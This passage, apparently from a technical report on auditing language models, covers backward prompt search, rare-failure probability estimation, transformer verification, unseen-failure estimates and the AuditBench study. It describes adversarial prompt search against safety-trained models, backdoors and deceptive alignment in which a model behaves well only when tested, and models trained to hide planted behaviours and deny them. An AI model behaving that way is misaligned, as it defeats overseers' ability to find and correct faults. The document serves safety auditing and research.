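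The sampler was tested on a small Llama model with 371 question-answer pairs. For the answer "Roger Federer", it produced a readable but clumsy question about the world's best men's tennis player in 2018. A judge model rated the sampler's question more plausible than those from three gradient-based methods in 329 of the 371 cases. However, those methods started from random tokens. GCG came much closer to the sampler when it started from the reverse model's prompts and had a fluency term, so a large part of the advantage came from the starting point.

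The sampled questions also don't always produce the intended answer. One question about leading racing drivers, sampled for "Sebastian Vettel", made the model answer "Lewis Hamilton".

The algorithm is guaranteed to sample correctly only if it runs long enough, and here it accepted only about 2% of its proposed changes. Nando Tezoh and colleagues conclude that it explores the posterior well because two ways of proposing changes reached similar average probabilities. This is fairly weak evidence because both versions started from the same reverse model and may have stayed near their starting prompts.

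### Look-ahead, GFlowNets and diffusion models

Sequential Monte Carlo builds many sequences at once, one token at a time. After each token, it copies the promising sequences and drops the others. The difficulty is that the score usually depends on the finished text. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains look-ahead functions, called twist functions, to estimate the score that an unfinished sequence will eventually get. If ψ is this estimate, the method weights each beginning x₁…xₜ in proportion to

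p(x₁…xₜ) ψ(x₁…xₜ)

When the target is "over the lazy dog", a good look-ahead function would give "The quick brown" a high value before the prompt is finished. A poor one wastes sequences, but the method can still sample correctly if it uses enough sequences. The paper applied the method to sampling undesirable outputs, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and filling gaps in a text. Gap filling is closest to finding a prompt, because the new text has to fit what comes after it.

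A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to sample each prompt x with probability proportional to a reward R(x). It should therefore also return lower-reward prompts, though less often, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning favours the prompts with the highest reward. If R(x) = p(x) p(y|x), where y is the given output, the GFlowNet samples from the posterior p(x|y).

Training usually requires an estimate of Z, the sum of the rewards of all prompts, and GFlowNets are known for unstable training and mode collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing two prompts at a time. The correct sampler satisfies

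log q(x₁) − log q(x₂) = log R(x₁) − log R(x₂)

and Z doesn't appear. In the typing example, the request for typing practice should come up 5.1 times as often as the request to repeat the phrase. They also reduce the influence of noisy rewards and add a term that discourages gibberish.

A GFlowNet can be too sensitive to rewards with sharp peaks, and the settings that balance reward and diversity are hard to choose. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) therefore uses a GFlowNet only to collect high-reward prompts, then trains a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. The result depends less on these settings, but the final sampler is no longer trained to sample prompts in exact proportion to their posterior probability.

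Diffusion language models can learn the joint probability p(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y, instead of only predicting text from left to right. Dividing p(x, y) by p(y) gives p(x|y), so a single pretrained model can be used to sample candidate prompts for any output. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) points out that this requires no training against a particular target model. The candidates reflect which prompts and responses occur together in text generally, so they are useful to the extent that the target model has learned similar patterns.

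### How close do samplers get to the posterior?

The true posterior over prompts is usually unknown, so it is hard to tell how well any of these methods approximate it. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for replies in *PosteriorBench*. They generated 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts with a small Qwen model, then used simple text rules to find replies with rare features, such as a Chinese character or the word "goblin". This gave them genuine examples for comparison in 21 tasks, with features that occur in between one in 100,000 and one in ten replies.

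No method was accurate while using little computation. Asking for the behaviour in a system prompt takes little computation, but the results barely improved after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning on genuine examples matched those results only after about a million runs, and then continued to improve. GFlowNets and sequential Monte Carlo with learned look-ahead functions were no more efficient than fine-tuning. They usually did worst on the rarest features, where they found few examples to learn from.

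Methods that need little compute can have very large errors. On a task where the model occasionally swears while explaining an idiom, the best system prompt had a KL divergence of 25.2 from the true distribution. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, it made its replies about 90 billion times more likely than they should have been. Fine-tuning on genuine examples had a divergence of 4.3, or a factor of about 74, but it took 3.7 million runs, compared with 19,000 for the system prompt.

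Mixing several system prompts covered more of the true distribution without making the replies less realistic. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to combine investigators from different rounds. It also helped to blend the sampler's predictions with the original model's for the first few tokens, then let the original model write the rest.

These results may not carry over fully to prompts. Xun and colleagues told each method only whether a reply had the feature, while a search for prompts can often use p(y|x), which measures how close a prompt is to working. Several of the methods were designed for such graded scores. Xun and colleagues suggest extending the approach to prompts by adding a model that simulates users, so that each sample contains both a prompt and a reply.

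### How many samples are enough?

A proposal distribution can be useful to an auditor even if it differs from the posterior, as long as some of its prompts work. Let α be the chance that one sampled prompt works. If the samples are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − α)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^N

For a 95% chance of at least one success in N samples, (1 − α)^N must be at most 0.05, which gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α). With α = 0.005, this is 598 samples. For small α, the number is roughly 3/α, so a proposal distribution that makes α ten times larger needs about a tenth as many samples.

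The typing example shows how much a good proposal distribution can help. The phrase appears in 7.38 of every million replies, so an auditor who draws prompts from ordinary use needs about 406,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the auditor draws prompts from the posterior and runs each one once, 33% of the replies contain the phrase, and eight prompts are enough for the same chance.

The formula applies to one target output at a time. Suppose α is 10% for half of the outputs and zero for the other half. If we use the average α of 5%, the formula gives a success rate of 72% across the outputs after 25 samples. The true rate is 46%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many samples the auditor draws.

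*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports that GCG succeeded on 1% of requests against a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks, while prompts sampled from a diffusion model succeeded on 88%. A failed search is therefore evidence only about the prompts it was likely to find. After 598 failed samples, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that α is below 0.5% for that sampler and output, but α may be much higher for a different sampler on the same model.

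## How can the probability of a rare output be estimated when no failing input is at hand?

An auditor who has found no failing input may still want to know how likely a failure is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the reason that multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures. A probability also lets a developer compare two versions of a model when neither has failed in testing.

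### What a clean test allows

If n independent draws all pass, the same calculation as for the purity of a box gives a 95% upper limit on the failure probability p. The limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about

−ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

If an auditor samples three thousand inputs and sees no failures, the failure probability can be bounded below one in a thousand. Bounding it below one in a billion takes three billion samples without a failure. These bounds assume that the samples come from the distribution of inputs in use and that the auditor recognises every failure. Getting a tighter bound from the same number of samples requires more information than whether each one passed or failed.

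### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal distribution q that favours failures, then corrects for this bias by weighting each failure. If p(x) is the probability of input x in actual use, a failing input counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of draws.

In the two-region network, inputs in use follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the network fails on inputs above 7 or below −7. Suppose the auditor instead draws inputs from q, a normal distribution with mean 7 and the same standard deviation. About half the draws fail. An input of 7.5 is about 1,100 times more common under q than in use, so the auditor gives it a weight of 0.00091. An input of 8.5 gets a weight of 0.00016.

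With 1,000 draws, the estimate will be about 0.023%, and its standard error will be about 6% of that value. Plain sampling would need about a million draws to measure the right-hand region as precisely.

But the true failure probability is 0.047%. The estimate is only half as large because the draws never reach the left-hand region, and the standard error is small despite this omission. In theory the method is still correct on average, because about one draw in 800 billion would land at −7 or below, and a draw at −7 would count as 96 million. But no sample of realistic size would include one. Drawing half the inputs around −7 would fix the problem, but only an auditor who suspected failures there would know to do it.

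The ideal proposal distribution is the posterior over failing inputs. Every draw from it would have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so one draw would be enough. But computing that weight requires already knowing the failure probability.

### Four estimators on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested this approach, along with one that doesn't look for failing inputs, on language models with one, two and four layers. They used each approach to estimate how often a target token would be the model's top choice for the next token when the prompt's tokens were drawn independently. The targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the models were small enough that Wu and Hilton could check these by running 4.3 billion random prompts for each of eight input distributions.

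Two of the methods use importance sampling:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the prompt separately. It uses token gradients to score how much each possible token favours the target, and draws high-scoring tokens more often. The weight of a prompt is then easy to compute, as a product of one ratio per position. But if "hot dog" and "ice cream" both work, ITGIS will also draw "hot cream" and "ice dog".
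- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole prompts and moves between them by small random edits, so it can learn which tokens work together. Successive prompts are similar, however, and the chain may stay within one group of failing prompts.

The other two use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary prompts, record its internal activity, and estimate how often that activity would favour the target:

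- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, and fits a normal distribution to the gap. If the average gap is 20 and the standard deviation is 4, the target wins only when the gap is five standard deviations smaller than average, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. The answer is very sensitive to the fit. With a standard deviation of 4.5, it would be 15 times higher.
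- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each internal state into a part that favours or disfavours the target and a remainder. It then pairs every part of the first kind with every remainder. From 10,000 prompts it gets 100 million combinations, enough to see much rarer events. This treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

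The size of the lead depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate p̂ is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, each method's estimates were adjusted with a formula that was fitted to the true probabilities and can turn a zero into a small positive number.

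Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the adjustment uses the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. They repeated the comparison without it, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Both importance samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets because they had found no prompt that produced them, a serious weakness that the adjustment had hidden. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets.

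The reference values are also uncertain. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Another way to estimate a small probability is to break it into larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this for replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which are costly to produce. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, their method, RARETRAP, worked as follows:

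1. Run the model on 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens.
2. Make small changes to the prompts behind those replies, keeping only changes that still give at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. Repeat from there. The longest tenth now had at least 8,118 tokens.
4. Repeat once more. Of these replies, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens.

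The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. It took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would find about one such reply on average. In four tests on open-weight models, the method's average estimates agreed with direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities.

The method works only if outputs that miss the target can be ranked by how close they come to it. When the target is a very long reply, for example, a reply of 8,000 tokens is closer than one of 800. A backdoor that does nothing until the exact trigger appears allows no such ranking, because every prompt without the trigger looks equally safe.

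Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea within a single reply. Their method doesn't change how the model generates text, but it shifts computation towards partial replies that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

Parulekar and Liu change the model's internal state in steps until the target token has the highest score. Internal states vary continuously, so this search is less likely than a search through prompts to find nothing. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, their method beat every competitor on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. An auditor worried mainly about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate overall.

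Some of the internal states may not correspond to any prompt, so both methods can count failures that no input could cause. Parulekar and Liu have not tested their method on larger models.

### Estimates that never reach a failure

For some models, no practical search could find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. But someone who understands the function can still estimate that a random input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of giving that output, because all outputs should be about equally common.

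The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to make this kind of estimate for neural networks. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it expects to be tested. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that examining the model's internals is more promising than testing it from outside.

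*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which Hilton co-wrote, takes a step in this direction. It calculates how each layer changes the statistics of the input distribution, such as the averages and spreads, without running the network on any sampled input. According to Parulekar and Liu, this can beat sampling, including for rare events. But the networks have random weights and normally distributed inputs. A trained model has structure that the calculation may not capture, such as a hidden rule about the year 2032.

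### One prompt, many possible replies

A chatbot that samples its replies at random can fail on a prompt it usually handles safely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 requests that they should refuse. When Llama-3.1 8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

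Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the replies to estimate such probabilities with less computation. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity, draw replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it. They can also mix the two models' predictions so that the unsafe version can produce any reply the original could.

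The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and mistakes by the model that judges whether a reply is harmful can make its estimates wrong.

For one request, the estimate for Qwen2.5 7B was exactly zero. That must be too low if the model samples from its full vocabulary, because every reply then has a nonzero probability. For a paraphrase with much the same meaning, the estimate was 14%. Other paraphrases also changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

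### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

In their 2025 paper on forecasting, Jones and colleagues measure how likely each prompt in a small test set is to elicit the behaviour, then use these probabilities to predict the highest one among many more prompts. If the behaviour is writing a fixed sentence, they calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. If many different replies would count, they sample replies repeatedly and measure how often the behaviour appears.

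Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. In extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which means that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

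In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. In a made-up example, the factor is 3/4:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
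| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A small error in the measurements can become a larger error in the forecast. If the value measured at 1,000 prompts were 2.5 times lower, the forecast for a million prompts would be about 5.5 times lower.

The main tests used 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. The researchers forecast from 100 to 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000, or 500,000 for the chance of at least one failure. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude:

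| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Underestimates give false reassurance.

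The errors were smaller for more common behaviours. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist being shut down, under different system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. When no test prompt had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a forecast is most useful, the error was 0.14.

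Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would span six orders of magnitude. They expect the same line to hold over that range but have not checked it.

The line could also be wrong if the distribution of scores is not of the Gumbel type. If the scores have a ceiling, the forecast will eventually be too high, and if very high scores are more common than the Gumbel type allows, it will be too low. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that attempts to identify the type from evaluation data can easily mislead. It recommends checking how well the curve fits and whether the answer changes when the cut-off for "high" scores moves. Jones and colleagues leave tests of the fit to future work.

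*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains an agent so that a line fitted to a small set of tasks also predicts the worst results on a larger set. The training can only lower a task's risk score, never raise it, so the agent can't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

### When the inputs change

Each of these estimates holds for a particular source of inputs:

| Estimate | Assumed inputs |
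|---|---|
| 3/n limit | Independent draws from the inputs in use |
| Wu and Hilton's importance samplers | A distribution that gives the exact probability of every prompt |
| Activation extrapolation | The distribution that supplied the recorded prompts |
| Eshra and colleagues | Random 40-token prompts built with the help of a second model |
| Angell and colleagues | One fixed prompt |
| Jones and colleagues | Test and deployment prompts from the same distribution |

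The choice of the second model, which is used to build the prompts, can affect the estimate more than the choice of estimator. When Eshra and colleagues changed this model, the estimated probability of an overlong reply from one Nemotron model fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. They say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't measure how often failures occur in deployment.

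In the two-region network, moving the mean of the inputs from 0 to 2 raises the failure probability from 0.047% to 0.62%, although the network hasn't changed. If no input becomes more than K times as common, the failure probability can rise by at most a factor of K. An auditor who can put a limit on K can therefore allow for a change in the inputs in advance.

This doesn't help much against users who adapt. Once someone publishes a prompt that reliably causes the failure, other people can copy it, and K becomes very large. If one query in 10,000 is a copy, the failure rate is at least about one in 10,000, however rare the failure was before. Users can also repeat a prompt until it works. If a prompt causes the failure once in 1,000 replies, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of causing the failure at least once.

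Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on changing inputs or adaptive users. They suggest updating the forecast during deployment and using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning sign. This could detect a gradual change in what users ask, but a user who already has a prompt that triggers the failure may cause it before the forecast changes.

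## Can every failing prompt of a large language model be found?

No known method can find every failing prompt of a large language model, and a complete list would usually be too long to store. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ produced the unwanted output, 10⁵⁰ prompts would fail. A useful list would have to group prompts, much as a description of a ReLU network's preimage groups inputs into regions.

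### What counts as one group?

A short rule can describe an enormous number of prompts. Suppose a backdoored model fails whenever a specific five-token trigger appears anywhere in the prompt. In a 20-token prompt, the trigger can start at 16 positions and the other 15 tokens are free, so the rule covers about 1.6 × 10⁷⁶ prompts. The auditor can test the rule by filling the free positions at random and applying the purity formula for boxes. Even if every tested prompt fails, the model may also fail on prompts that follow other rules.

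Many failures don't follow such an exact rule. Another approach is to convert each failing prompt into a single embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then groups prompts whose embeddings are close together. The number of groups depends on how close the embeddings must be to count as one group. In the earlier example about typing practice, the thousand wordings of the request could form one group or several hundred.

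Prompts with similar meanings don't always lead a model to its output in the same way. "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" and "The quick brown fox jumps" may have similar embeddings because they contain parts of the same sentence, but the model completes the first by copying and the second from memory. Requests to repeat two unrelated phrases may have very different embeddings even though the model answers both by copying.

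People or a second model can also label each prompt by its strategy or the kind of harm it causes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six threat categories a search has triggered. A search gets a full score once it finds one failure in each category, no matter how many others remain. *WeirdChat* lists more than 1,300 patterns, so the same failing prompts could count as six groups under one scheme and over a thousand under another.

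### How far does proof reach?

An auditor wouldn't need to worry about missing groups if a verifier could prove that every prompt outside the known ones is safe. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verification tools on more than 3,600 tasks. Each task asks whether any input in a given region makes a network break a given rule. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which solved 94% of the tasks in the main track. Its results varied with the kind of network:

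| Networks | Parameters | Tasks solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, were harder to verify than convolutional networks with dozens of times as many parameters. The transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Each colour value could change by no more than 1/255 of its range. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but both sets of 200 tasks had a limit of 100 seconds per task and left out the easiest cases.

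Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but false proofs may have gone undetected because the task designers had removed most images with known failures. The organisers marked ten of ACT's results on other tasks as incorrect, and it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks.

One set of tasks tests reliability using networks with hidden failures that ordinary gradient searches tend to miss. SuperSimple, a basic tool that looks for failures with a gradient search, found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45, although the organisers marked one of its other answers in this set as incorrect. A failed gradient search can be poor evidence of safety, even in networks of under two million parameters.

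### Why attention is harder than a ReLU layer

An attention head lets one token draw information from others. The head computes a list of numbers called a query for the receiving token, and two more lists, a key and a value, for each token it can draw from. It scores each of these tokens by multiplying matching entries of the query and key and adding the products. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

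A verifier has to bound each of those products. Suppose an entry q of the query and the matching entry k of the key can each be anything from −1 to 1. Two flat planes lie on or above the product qk everywhere in this range:

q − k + 1 and −q + k + 1

The first plane is exact at three of the four corners. At the fourth, where q = 1 and k = −1, it gives 3 although the product is −1. The second plane has the same error at the opposite corner. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two:

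(1 − α)(q − k + 1) + α(−q + k + 1)

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the method can adjust α by gradient steps, as PREMAP does with the slopes for ReLUs.

They tested the method on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, allowing small changes to the embedding of a single word. With six layers, the method could prove the classification safe for changes up to 3.6 times as large as the previous best method could. With one layer, the two methods performed about equally well. This suggests that the errors of looser bounds build up from layer to layer. Liu, Zhang and Zhao describe the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

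The number of products grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each attention score is a sum of 64 products. If every token can attend to itself and all earlier tokens, a 20-token prompt involves about 1.9 million products and a 1,000-token prompt about 4.6 billion.

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that the products in attention, rather than the softmax, make it hard to find an attention head's worst case. If the reading token and another token can both vary within boxes, finding the worst case of a single head is NP-hard, even with only two tokens. The problem becomes easier if each token has to come from a list.

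To see why, let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its value in the direction that the auditor cares about. The head's output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0

Once the reading token is fixed, each term of the sum depends on only one other token, so the algorithm can choose the best token for each position separately. It adjusts λ until the largest possible sum is zero, and does this for every possible reading token. For 20 positions and 100,000 tokens, this requires computing about 1.9 × 10¹¹ scores, instead of running the model on each of 10¹⁰⁰ prompts.

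This shortcut works only in the first layer. From the second layer on, the numbers at each position depend on several tokens, so the algorithm can no longer choose the tokens separately.

For cases without an exact solution, Ataei gives bounds that were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of standard linear methods on the attention heads of GPT-2 small. These bounds cover one head at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to carry bounds through several layers of pretrained transformers, but the method has to approximate the softmax, the normalisation steps and the activation functions.

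### From embeddings to real prompts

Most of these proofs cover a continuous region of embeddings, which may contain very few real tokens. An auditor who only wants to know what happens when one token changes doesn't need a proof. A 20-token prompt has about two million variants that differ in one token, and the auditor can run the model on all of them. But about 1.9 trillion variants differ in two tokens, so testing them all is impractical.

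One set of tasks in the competition, safeNLP, uses regions built from groups of real sentences. Its designers took a sentence, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is a robot, and generated rewordings that kept its meaning. They converted these into embeddings and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The task was to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

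The best tools proved that 418 of 1,080 boxes in embedding space contain no misclassified point, and they found a misclassified point in each of the other 662. Such a point may not correspond to any sentence. A box may also leave out rewordings that the designers didn't generate, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings.

Deployed chatbots are much harder to verify than the vision transformers in the competition. Llama 3.3 70B, which is far from the largest model in use, has nearly a million times as many parameters. A chatbot also adds each token it writes to its own input, so a proof about a whole reply has to cover every step of writing it. And the auditor wants to cover all prompts, not only those close to a given example.

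### Can sampling show that nothing is missing?

An auditor who can't prove that the list is complete can keep sampling failing prompts until new groups stop appearing. If each draw from the proposal distribution has a 1% chance of landing in a particular group, 200 draws will miss that group with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If there are 100 such groups, 200 draws will miss about 13 of them on average. No number of draws will find a group that the proposal distribution never produces.

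Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

f₁/n

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of groups that appear exactly once. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 failing prompts and sorts them into 150 groups, 40 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next failing prompt belongs to a new group is 40/1,000, or 4%.

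The reason is that when the auditor removes one draw at random, its group is missing from the other 999 only if that group appeared exactly once in the full sample. This is true of 40 of the 1,000 draws.

The estimate depends on whether n counts only failures or every prompt run. If the auditor ran a million prompts to find those 1,000 failures, the chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind of failure is 40 in a million, not 4%.

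The Chao1 estimate, which *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies to samples from language models, estimates the number of unseen groups. It is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of groups seen twice. If 20 groups in the example appear twice, about 40 are unseen. So about a fifth of all groups could be unseen even though they account for only 4% of the failures.

Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, can estimate how many groups of failing prompts remain unfound by comparing two searches. Suppose one team finds 60 groups and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second team found half of the first team's groups, so it probably found about half of all groups, which puts the total at about 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are missing. This assumes that the searches are independent and that all groups are equally easy to find. Two teams with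 similar tools will tend to find the same easy groups, which makes the estimated total too low.

### What an unseen-mass estimate depends on

These estimates depend on the rule for forming groups. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* points out that a method that compares wording may treat paraphrases as different groups, which raises f₁ and the estimated number of missing groups. Very broad groups lower the estimate. With only six categories, each will probably appear at least twice in a large sample, so the estimate falls to zero even though each category may still contain unseen kinds of failure.

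Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error of the Good–Turing estimate that holds for any distribution. With 1,000 draws, the bound is 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, and reducing it to one point takes about 260,000 draws. The error is usually smaller than the bound, but *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns that the estimate varies widely between samples.

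*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the total probability of outcomes missing from a sample to within a given percentage of its true value for every distribution. An auditor looking for very rare failures therefore can't rely on such an estimate to tell an unseen probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

Most importantly, the estimate f₁/n applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas illustrate this with software testing in *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026). If the sample comes from a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, f₁/n estimates the chance that the fuzzer will find something new. If it comes from reports by a representative group of users, f₁/n estimates the chance that the next user will encounter a new fault.

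The estimate f₁/n is conservative only on average, though they call it a conservative upper bound. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common faults and 25 draws, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in just 53% of samples. A developer who treats a single estimate as a safe limit could easily be wrong.

The estimate can be misleading for prompts found by the investigators described earlier. An investigator that has collapsed onto "repeat after me" prompts might return 1,000 prompts from a single group. No group appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That is roughly right for this investigator, which will probably keep producing the same kind of prompt, but it is no evidence that other kinds of prompt are safe.

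Red-teaming studies of language models don't seem to report Good–Turing or capture–recapture estimates, although the procedure by Li, Hays and colleagues for unknown unknowns bounds a similar probability for AI systems in general. Reporting f₁ (the number of failure groups found exactly once), along with the sampler and the grouping rule, would take little extra work and at least show whether a search was still finding new failures when it stopped.

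### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Tests on models with planted behaviours can measure what auditors miss, because the researchers know what they planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

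They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model without being told what to look for, then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

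Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a tool. They repeated every audit 16 times. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
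| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion lets the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of its reply. All three were much more useful when another model generated many different prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts for text completion, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of the runs.

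Tools that look inside the model helped in some cases. With one set of models that criticise AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, which showed activity related to AI governance. But tools could also distract the agent with false leads, because steering towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

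The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents. On the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger agent might do better, but behaviours that arise by accident may be harder to find than ones planted by such narrow training.

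### Can an auditor search backward without knowing the output?

None of the AuditBench tools takes a named output and searches for prompts that produce it. Prefilling comes fairly close because it fixes part of a reply, but it shows how the reply continues, not which prompts lead to it. An auditor could run a backward search for each item on a list of feared outputs. Of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, such a list would probably include flattery but probably not hidden messages about AI welfare that appear only when the model infers it is generating training data.

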